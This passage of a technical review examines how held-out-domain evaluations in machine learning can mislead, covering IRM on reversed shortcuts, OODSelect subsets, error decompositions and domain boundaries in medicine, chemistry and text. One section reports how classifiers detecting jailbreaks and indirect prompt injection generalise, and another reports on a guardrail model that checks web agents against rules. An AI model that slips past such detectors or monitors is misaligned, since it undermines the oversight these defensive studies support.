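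A more direct check is to train two models, one on the original data and one on data rebalanced so that the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label, and test both on the held-out domain. If the second model does better, the split penalises the shortcut. This requires identifying the shortcut first, which is easy for coloured digits but hard for tissue slides.

### The defence of natural shifts

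Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because their shifts occur in practice and cause large drops in performance. A shift can meet both criteria without reversing a shortcut. ERM does much worse on iWildCam images from new cameras than on images from old ones, and an ecologist who is about to install more cameras needs to know that, whatever the cause. The lines that Miller and colleagues found between ID and OOD accuracy do not follow the diagonal where the two are equal, so a predictable loss can still be large.

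A benchmark full of reversed shortcuts could also mislead. If shortcuts mostly keep working in the domains where people use a model, a method that discards them loses accuracy without any benefit. In the toy example with $p=0.80$, it loses 5 points.

A good score on a natural shift may not carry over to a different kind of shift. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a shortcut. The patients who most need the model don't have a tube, so for them the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Testing at more hospitals that also X-ray patients after treatment would not reveal this problem, because the model would still be accurate on their images.

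### IRM when the shortcut reverses

If benchmarks rarely penalise shortcuts, methods designed to remove them have had few chances to show any benefit. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, gave IRM such a chance with text. The usual version of IRM minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss of model $\Phi$ in training domain $e$, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether making all the model's outputs larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that domain. A shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time in one domain and 70 per cent in another deserves more confidence in the first than in the second. No single model can suit both while relying on it, so the penalty remains. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty count for more.

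Each experiment had two training domains, where the shortcut was helpful but not equally strong, and a test domain where it was completely reversed. There were three kinds of shortcut. The first was an inserted word that usually matched the label, much like the colours in Coloured MNIST. The second was a word that depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the label. The third came from selecting mostly examples in which some feature agreed with the label. The tasks were to judge whether book reviews were helpful, sort news by topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plots.

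| Shortcut | Task | ID, ERM | ID, IRM | OOD, ERM | OOD, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Inserted word | news | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Inserted word | film plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Hidden variable | book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Hidden variable | news | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Hidden variable | film plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
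| Selection | book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | news | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | film plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine settings, IRM had higher OOD accuracy than ERM, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lower ID accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Anyone choosing between them by ID accuracy would have picked the wrong one every time. Training-domain validation has the same weakness, which helps to explain why IRM barely beat ERM on Coloured MNIST in DomainBed with this selection rule. Misspecified splits therefore can't be the only reason ERM was so hard to beat.

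IRM also requires the shortcut's strength to differ between training domains. Grunenwald and colleagues varied this difference between two domains and found that even a small one was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut. With no difference to detect, IRM behaves like ERM.

They then tried a naturally occurring association between gender and profession in short biographies, but set its strength artificially. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the professional stereotype 99 per cent of the time in one training domain and 80 per cent in the other, and reversed the association in the test domain. Over ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, IRM raised average OOD accuracy from 43.4 to 78.8 per cent. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1 per cent, which is below chance, though far above ERM's 8.4.

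The gain almost vanished in a less one-sided test. The shortcut was an actor's name inserted into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The test combined unaltered reviews with reviews containing the matching or the misleading name. ERM scored 73.9 per cent overall, and IRM scored 74.5 with a moderate penalty and 70.4 with a strong one. On the reviews with misleading names, however, the strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4 to 67.1 per cent. The overall score combines cases where the name helps with cases where it hurts, so it mostly obscures how much a model relies on the name.

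All of these experiments favour IRM in one respect, because Grunenwald and colleagues froze a pretrained language model and trained only a linear classifier on top, whereas DomainBed fine-tunes a whole network. They warn that a network with many more adjustable weights may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust. Theoretical work supports such doubts. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025) quotes Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM".

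The choice of domains may matter as much as the size of the network. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). In that study, IRM helped little when the training domains were genres of text, but it did better when the researchers built the domains to differ in how often a known bias appeared.

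## Failures hidden inside the held-out average

Accuracy on a held-out domain is an average over its examples, so a model can improve on most of them while getting worse on the rest. Suppose we test two tumour classifiers on 1,000 tissue patches from a held-out hospital. On 800 of the patches, classifier A is right 80 per cent of the time and classifier B 90 per cent. On the other 200, A is right 70 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. B has the higher overall accuracy, 82 per cent to 78, although it is 20 points worse on a fifth of the patches.

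The same thing can happen across a large collection of models. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies held-out example $j$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. Across the models, the covariance between ID accuracy and held-out accuracy is the average of the covariances for the $d$ individual examples:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{ID}},A_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{ID}},Z_j)$$

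The left side is positive whenever the terms on the right are positive on average, so a plot of the models can show accuracy on the line even when many of those terms are negative.

### Photos that better models get wrong

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, plotted how often networks classified each image correctly against the networks' overall accuracy. The curve usually rises, but for some images it falls. In one photo labelled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate networks detected a football, which led them to predict something other than the label.

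They then built a test set of these images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, keeping only photos that a fine-tuned CLIP model classified correctly. For each class, they selected the 100 photos on which small networks trained on CIFAR-10 most clearly got worse as their overall accuracy rose. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60 to 80 per cent, accuracy on these 1,000 photos fell by about 20 points. A type of network not used in the selection showed the same pattern.

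The CLIP filter was meant to remove wrong labels. If someone has labelled a photo of a cat "dog", a better model is more likely to answer "cat", which the test counts as an error. Without the filter, the photos might have revealed only labelling mistakes.

### How OODSelect searches for a subset

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find large groups of this kind in DomainBed and WILDS datasets. It works as follows:

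1. Train many models on the training domains, varying the architecture, pretraining, initial weights and hyperparameters.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record which held-out examples it gets right.
3. Divide the models at random, with 60 per cent for the search, 20 per cent for choosing the search settings and 20 per cent for the final test.
4. Fix a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ held-out examples that give the lowest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset.
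5. Calculate the correlation again on the test models.

Let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Let $a$ be the list of the models' ID accuracies and $b(s)$ the list of their accuracies on the subset, both after the probit transform. The search tries to solve

$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(a,b(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j}s_j=S$$

Trying every subset is impossible. There are 6,122 images from the held-out camera in Terra Incognita, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 of them has more than 1,100 digits. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, and replace the strict size limit with a penalty:

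$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(a,b(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j}s_j\Big)^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalises missing the target size more heavily. This version has gradients, so the optimiser that trains neural networks can also adjust $s$, but it may not find the best subset. At one Camelyon17 hospital, the correlation was −0.91 for 1,000 patches and −0.99 for 5,000, but +0.07 for 2,500.

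### Results by dataset

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of "accuracy on the line". The table gives the largest subset they list for each dataset at that threshold. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Held-out data | Models | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
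|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 5" | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 4" | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
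| Terra Incognita, camera L46 | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Smaller subsets often have stronger correlations. For 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77. The X-ray models trained on four public collections and had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. (The paper's plot of the 55,000 X-rays has a correlation of −0.60, and 0.86 for the full set, which do not match its table of results.)

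The evidence from PACS is weak. Its correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17, and the rank correlation was positive for every subset of 50 or more sketches. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold with rank correlations. That is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but not for the 60,000 patches from "hospital 5", where a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative value.

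The two Camelyon17 hospitals are also probably two of the three in the WILDS training set, rather than the ones WILDS holds out, which have far fewer patches. This may partly explain why the full data showed a strong positive correlation here, while Miller and colleagues found no clear trend.

### What a subset of 55,000 X-rays means

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the data in a new setting. The two percentages match the reported subset sizes for PACS and the X-rays, but the results do not support so strong a claim. On PACS, the correlation was only −0.30, and a correlation does not measure how many points the better models lose.

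Better models also don't necessarily do worse on every X-ray in the subset. The covariances are averaged across images, so a group with strongly negative values can offset a larger group with slightly positive ones. The correlation was −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays, −0.83 for 50,000 and about zero for 60,000, so the size of the affected group depends heavily on the threshold.

The result for 60,000 X-rays is striking in its own right, though. If better models gain nothing on those images as a group, nearly all of the upward trend in the full set must come from the other 11,433, which are only 16 per cent of the total. (This ignores the probit transform, which makes the arithmetic approximate.)

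### Whether any search would find such a subset

One objection is that a search for negative correlations will find some by chance. A rough calculation for Terra Incognita shows how serious this could be. If every model's result on every image were a coin flip, some images would by luck favour the models with low ID accuracy. With about 1,800 models in the search, picking the 1,000 most favourable of the 6,122 images would produce a correlation of about −0.75, close to the reported −0.77.

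But the reported correlation comes from about 600 models that the search did not use. On those models, a subset chosen from coin flips would have a correlation of about zero, so holding them out is a good answer to the objection that the correlation is pure chance.

The test models might still be too similar to the search models. A ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 probably make many of the same mistakes, and a random split can put one in each group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search, keeping whole families of architectures, such as ResNets, on one side of the split. They report that the correlations changed in strength but their conclusions did not. The example they show is the X-rays, which gave the strongest results, so it is less clear how well the smaller effects would hold under the same test.

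They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways to pick a subset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, at 0.89 for 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, so small size alone does not cause the reversal. The 1,000 images that models most often misclassified had a correlation of −0.24, much weaker than OODSelect's −0.77, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the Terra Incognita result.

That comparison is less convincing elsewhere. For 5,000 patches from "hospital 5", the most misclassified patches had a correlation of −0.44 and OODSelect's had −0.43. Many of the smallest "most misclassified" subsets had a correlation of exactly zero, probably because every model got every example wrong, leaving no variation between models to correlate.

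Wrong labels are a bigger worry, and separating the models gives no protection against them. In a task with two classes, a model that identifies the true class with probability $p$ will match a wrong label with probability $1-p$. Since

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

a subset made up entirely of wrong labels would have a correlation close to −1, whatever the architecture. The three largest shares in the table all come from two-class tasks. The X-ray collections also differ in their annotation guidelines, so a model that learned the training labels well could lose accuracy on images that MIMIC-CXR labels by other rules. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not report a label filter like the one Kaplun and colleagues used.

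### Zero-shot models

The zero-shot accuracy of vision-language models like CLIP is some evidence against wrong labels in the selected subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested several of these models and found that ID accuracy and subset accuracy were positively correlated on every image dataset. The minimum correlations were 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most of the labels in a subset were wrong, better zero-shot models should have scored lower on it.

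This argument works best for everyday photos. A general-purpose model may do little better than guessing on tissue slides or X-rays. If it gives nearly every image the same answer, its accuracy depends mainly on how common each class is, and a high correlation would not be evidence about the labels.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not treat the positive correlations as evidence of robustness. In their experiment, an ordinary model with high ID accuracy has learned the training domains well, including any shortcuts they contain. A zero-shot model has not had that training. If the ID images and the selected images are both new to it, a more capable model should do better on both. If its pretraining data included these public datasets, neither set is new. Neither case tests what happens when a model learns a shortcut from one domain and is then evaluated on another.

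Kaplun and colleagues similarly found that networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights did better on the 1,000 selected photos as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. But pretraining does not always remove the problem, since the models used for OODSelect included pretrained networks too.

### What the examples have in common

A negative correlation is more useful if the examples share a feature that a doctor or an ecologist could recognise. In Terra Incognita, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues show partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures among the selected images, and well-centred bobcats in daylight among the rest. These examples are consistent with a model using daylight as a shortcut, but a few pictures are not enough to show that it does.

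Only the X-rays had metadata that allowed a proper test. Almost the same proportion of images had no finding in the subset (39 per cent) as in the full set (38 per cent), so a different mix of labels does not explain the reversal. The share recorded as having "Pleural Other", a condition of the lining of the lungs, rose from 61 to 68 per cent. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly.

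Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). The comparison does not quite show this, because a condition can be more common in the subset even if better models do better on patients who have it. A direct test would calculate the correlation for all patients with pleural conditions. Enlarged cardiomediastinum is also missing from the paper's list of significant differences.

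For the other datasets, their evidence is that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random subsets would. But all the searches for a dataset use the same record of right and wrong answers. Even if coin flips had decided which answers were right, the 500 most extreme images would be among the 1,000 most extreme, so the overlap shows that the search is consistent but not that the images share a meaning.

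Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also used language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart. The descriptions for PACS included "extreme weather conditions", although the held-out images are sketches. Those for VLCS included X-rays, although its classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers acknowledge that this method did not give consistent results.

The final test also uses new models on the same images. It shows that the pattern on these X-rays carries over to other models, but not that 77 per cent of the hospital's next patients would belong to a similar group. To test that, researchers would need a rule for identifying members of the group without running the models, and new images to apply it to.

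In the abstract of the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging different kinds of examples, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's "is often". Even so, the results qualify the proposal by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues to judge whole splits as well specified or misspecified, because one split can contain some examples that penalise a shortcut and others that reward it.

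### Four causes of one error

A held-out error rate can also combine different causes. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate them by treating a network as two parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier on top turns those numbers into a label. Keeping the extractor fixed, they measure four errors:

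| Error | Classifier on top | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | the trained one | training domains |
| $E_1$ | the best one for the held-out domain | held-out domain |
| $E_2$ | the best one for all domains together | held-out domain |
| $E_3$ | the trained one | held-out domain |

$E_3$ is the usual held-out error, and it splits into

$$E_3=\underbrace{E_0}_{\text{underfitting}}+\underbrace{(E_1-E_0)}_{\text{inseparability}}+\underbrace{(E_2-E_1)}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{(E_3-E_2)}_{\text{non-invariance}}$$

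Suppose the four errors are 5, 12, 15 and 30 per cent. Underfitting on the training domains accounts for 5 points of the held-out error. Another 7 arise because no linear classifier using these features can separate the new domain's classes any better. Misalignment adds 3 points, because a classifier that has to work on every domain does slightly worse on this one. The last 15 are avoidable in principle, because training missed a classifier that works reasonably well on every domain.

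Galstyan and colleagues applied this to a version of Coloured MNIST in which each domain has its own colour for each digit. Most methods had errors above 80 per cent on unseen domains, yet underfitting and inseparability were close to zero. The features contained enough information to recognise the digits, but the classifier could not use it in new colours. In one run, held-out accuracy barely changed and the error stayed above 70 per cent throughout training, even though the main cause of the error gradually shifted from underfitting to the other three causes.

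On Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the better models, and it varied greatly between random seeds. Retraining only the classifier would not have fixed this, because the features had lost information about tissue from the new hospital. Galstyan and colleagues noticed that this information loss tended to appear after the first few epochs, as the features of different hospitals became harder to tell apart. Many domain generalisation methods encourage this similarity, but on Camelyon17 it did not correlate with the held-out error.

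They therefore tried freezing the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and training only the classifier:

| Training on Camelyon17 | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| ERM, frozen features | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| ERM, frozen features, no weight decay | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| IRM, frozen features | 14.7 | 8.1 |
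| Estimated lower limit with these features | 12.3 | 6.2 |

Freezing may not account for all of the large drop from 28.7 to 7.7 per cent. The network trained from random weights was a DenseNet-121, so the comparison also changes the architecture and adds pretraining. Fine-tuning the same pretrained ResNet-50 would have isolated the effect of freezing.

The lower limit is also unreliable, because ERM without weight decay beat it by 2.6 points at the validation hospital. Galstyan and colleagues explain that their fitted classifiers may miss the true optimum. They also label the limit $E_1$ in the text but $E_2$ in the table, and only $E_1$ is a true limit, because a classifier that ignores the training domains can do better than $E_2$ on the held-out domain.

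Inseparability has the same weakness as the gap between ID and OOD scores: it will also be high if the new hospital's slides are just harder to read. The method also assumes that classes are equally common in every domain, which is why Galstyan and colleagues did not use Terra Incognita. It requires labels from the held-out domain, so it can help diagnose a failure but not choose a model in advance.

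## How the choice of domain boundary changes the result

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation requires someone to decide what counts as a domain. For tissue slides, a domain could be a slide, a patient, a hospital or a country, and a model that works on new patients may still fail in a new country. Most image benchmarks divide images by categories that look natural, such as drawing style. Researchers who apply the method to text, body signals or chemical compounds often have to draw the boundaries themselves, and their scores depend heavily on where they draw them.

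### Holding out a dataset or a whole category

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that flag malicious prompts, meaning inputs written to make a language model misbehave. Each classifier is a logistic regression that reads the model's internal activations. The data are 105,000 prompts from 17 public sources. Fomin tested the same kind of classifier in three ways:

1. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, so every dataset appears in both training and test data.
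2. The second test holds out one dataset at a time.
3. The third holds out a whole category at a time, such as every dataset of direct harmful requests.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with one dataset held out. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. Holding out a whole category lowered AUC by another 0.028. Across four language models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower with one dataset held out than in cross-validation.

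The AUC gap may be somewhat inflated. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign and have no AUC of their own, so Fomin pools the predictions of 17 different classifiers. If one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, pooling lowers the AUC even when both rank their own prompts well. Accuracy avoids this problem, and it also fell on all six datasets that have an official test set:

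| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy on new prompts, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 |

(The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so a difference of a point or two means little.)

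When a dataset has only one label, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A classifier can learn that company emails are benign, for example, without learning anything about malice. To see whether this was possible, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1 per cent of the time using the raw activations and 96.6 per cent using a sparser version. Always choosing the largest dataset would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

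The datasets are easy to recognise, but this does not show that the first classifier relies on recognising them. To test this, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best separated the datasets. If these had carried only shortcuts, accuracy on held-out datasets should have risen. It fell by 1.75 points overall, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the dataset-separating directions therefore seem to carry both the source of a prompt and useful evidence about whether it is malicious. Deleting 14 individual features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

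The effect of holding out a whole category was very uneven:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks, which try to get round safety rules (2) | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect injection, with instructions hidden in other data (3) | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign prompts (5) | 94.2 | 90.5 |

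Overall accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but accuracy on harmful requests fell by 26.5 points. Fomin attributes the larger fall to the similarity of the two datasets in that category. When only one is held out, training on the other prepares the classifier for it.

Holding out one dataset at a time also reveals failures. The classifier caught 90.8 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 42.8 per cent of those in HarmBench when HarmBench was held out, even though AdvBench was in the training data for the HarmBench test. Fomin concludes that holding out datasets is more informative than holding out categories. But a developer who expects a new kind of malicious prompt needs the category test, because holding out a single dataset usually leaves prompts of the same kind in the training data. Holding out a whole category isn't always harder. Accuracy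 on one indirect-injection dataset rose by 9.9 points when the other two were also held out.

### Five websites from one pipeline

A small loss on held-out domains can mean that a model is robust or that the domains are alike. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained a language model with four billion parameters to judge whether a web agent, a program that carries out tasks on websites, has broken a given rule. One such rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step first. Their domains are five kinds of website:

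| Held-out domain | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 93.1 | 91.2 |
| Maps | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| Reddit | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Shopping | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| Shop administration | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Average | 93.3 | 90.8 |

Wen and colleagues read the small gap as evidence that the model learned rules of compliance that carry over between domains. They argue that a model that relied on domain-specific templates would have shown a much larger gap.

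That second argument applies only to templates that differ between domains. One agent produced all the action sequences in one simulated environment, WebArena. Wen and colleagues rewrote the actions using one small set of verbs, such as "click" and "scroll". GPT-4o drafted the rules for every domain, and another language model supplied most of the labels, following examples labelled by people. Holding out Reddit removes a website from training but leaves the agent, the wording of the rules and the labelling model unchanged. A shortcut based on any of these would work equally well on all five websites.

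Accuracy was 90.1 per cent on the paper's main test, which uses new action sequences from familiar websites, and 90.8 per cent on unfamiliar websites. The two test sets are not strictly comparable, but unfamiliar websites seem to have been no harder, which suggests that the websites do not differ much for this task.

Some evidence supports Wen and colleagues' reading. Llama-3.3-70B reached 90.5 per cent on the main test without any training on the benchmark, so a general ability to compare actions with a rule is enough for a high score. The smaller model may have learned this ability. But when people relabelled 287 examples, they agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89.8 per cent of the time, so a model that matches those labels 90.8 per cent of the time may partly be imitating the labelling model. A test with a different agent, rules written by people and human labels would help to decide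 between these explanations. Wen and colleagues list coding agents and company workflows among the settings still to be tested.

### One bad domain in four

In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2026) estimated task load, or how demanding a task is, from signals such as heartbeat and eye movements. The data come from two studies, one of 51 people using a driving simulator and one of 37 people playing two video games. Both groups also did the *n-back* test, in which participants compare each symbol with one shown a few steps earlier.

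All the results below are for people who were not in the training data. They are given as AUROC, another name for AUC, so 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Trained on the same task | Task held out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| Overcooked! 2 (game) | 0.784 | 0.719 | 0.065 |
| Hogwarts Legacy (game) | 0.878 | 0.786 | 0.092 |
| Driving | 0.879 | 0.411 | 0.468 |

The loss was less than 0.10 on three of the four tasks, but on driving the model did worse than chance. The average loss of 0.17 is therefore not typical of any task, and on its own it would suggest a moderate loss on all four.

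The three small losses also depend on the boundary. With one game held out, the training data still include the other game and the n-back test, recorded in the same study with the same equipment. Oppelt and colleagues therefore also held out each study in full:

| Task | Task held out | Whole study held out |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked! 2 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| Hogwarts Legacy | 0.786 | 0.581 |
| Driving | 0.411 | 0.429 |

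Performance on the games fell almost to chance. For driving, the boundary made little difference because the model had already failed.

The shared n-back test helps to explain the difference. When the driving study was held out, AUROC on its n-back test fell by 0.098, although the task itself was in the training data from the other study. That fall estimates the cost of changing the people, equipment and recording period. Subtracting it from the loss on driving gives

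$$(0.888-0.429)-(0.787-0.689)=0.361$$

where the first number in each bracket is for a model trained on the driving study. Only about a fifth of the driving loss therefore comes from the change of study. For the games, the same subtraction leaves only 0.05 to 0.12, so most of their loss does come from that change. The calculation assumes that a new study costs the same on every task, which is plausible but untested.

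Using only n-back data, Oppelt and colleagues could also predict from a model's features which of the two studies a person belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81. As with the prompt classifiers, this shows that the features contained this information, but not how much the models used it.

### When everything changes at once

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used nine collections of texts by language learners, in seven languages, and held out collections for testing. They trained small models, called probes, to predict a writer's proficiency from the internal activations of seven language models. They measured agreement with the true levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

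| Model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline using text, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' average fell by about 35 per cent. The reported figure of 37.9 per cent does not match the paper's averages. The probes' lead over the crude baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of their gain from the language models did not carry over to new collections.

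Holding out a whole collection makes it harder to tell what failed to carry over, because a new collection can differ in language, essay topics, proficiency rating method and mix of levels all at once. The amount of related material left in training also varies. English and Portuguese have two collections each, so holding out one leaves the language in training, while holding out the only Arabic or Estonian collection removes the language altogether. The Czech, German and Italian texts all belong to the MERLIN project, so holding out one of them leaves related material from the other two.

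Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties specific to each collection, such as topic and language. Their results support that conclusion but cannot show which property matters most. Holding out a whole language, and then all of MERLIN, would begin to separate the effects of these properties.

### Held-out elements that are not far away

In materials science, researchers often hold out every compound that contains a certain element. This seems demanding because the model has never trained on that element's bonds. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 similar tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, holding out elements, rows of the periodic table or types of crystal symmetry. The models mostly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

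In 85 per cent of the tests that held out one element, a graph neural network had an $R^2$ above 0.95 on one large database. Simpler boosted decision trees did so in 68 per cent. To find out why, Li and colleagues checked how close the test compounds were to the training data:

1. Take the features that a model uses to represent each compound, and project them onto a two-dimensional map.
2. For each test compound at position $z$, estimate the density of the $n$ training compounds around it, where $z_i$ are their positions and $K$ is a Gaussian bump:

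$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(z-z_i)$$

3. Count the test compound as covered by the training data if the density is above 0.001.

| Held-out group | Test compounds covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| Any element in period 5 (the fifth row of the periodic table) | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Predictions were poor for most oxygen compounds, with an $R^2$ near 0 for the uncovered ones. Compounds of five or more elements, which other researchers had used to demonstrate an emergent ability to generalise, had a lower error than the ordinary in-distribution test set.

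Whether more training data helped depended on which group was held out. When compounds of five or more elements were held out, the error fell as the training set grew, but when hydrogen was held out, the error rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million compounds.

The density check is only approximate. A two-dimensional map loses information, the threshold is a choice, and density did not predict individual errors well. In most of these examples, the features also came from the trained network. If the network cannot distinguish a new element from a familiar one, the new element's compounds may look covered by the training data when they are not. This objection applies less to the period 5 result, which used fixed chemical descriptors.

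*MOOD* (2026), another materials benchmark, includes a more extreme case. Some held-out groups of highly symmetrical crystals were closer to the average training example than a random sample of in-distribution data was. Calling such a group "out of distribution" is misleading, even though the split rule excludes all its members from training.

Chemists have a similar problem with *scaffolds*, the core structures of molecules, which WILDS uses as domains in OGB-MolPCBA. According to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), molecules with different scaffolds can still be very similar. In experiments on 60 cancer cell datasets, holding out scaffolds gave higher scores than holding out clusters from a two-dimensional map of the molecules. The survey also cites evidence that splits designed to make training and test molecules very dissimilar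 underestimate performance in practice, and that training on older data and testing on newer is more realistic.

*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) argues that splitting by date also leaves related molecules on both sides, because chemists often work on one series for a decade. That overlap is realistic for a team continuing such a series, but the score will probably be too high for a team starting a new one.

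### Checking a boundary

A simple first check is to find the nearest training example to each held-out example and do the same for ordinary ID test examples. If the two sets of distances are similar, the boundary has not moved the test data far. For molecules, a common measure is Tanimoto similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of structural features in two molecules, it is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

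*Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a method that splits molecules so that no two on opposite sides of the boundary are more similar than a chosen threshold.

The distance between domains depends on which features are used to calculate it. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that materials with different overall compositions or structures may have similar arrangements around individual atoms, and proposes clustering materials by those arrangements instead. A large distance can also be irrelevant to the task. For example, two websites may have easily distinguishable menus but require the same judgement about a rule.

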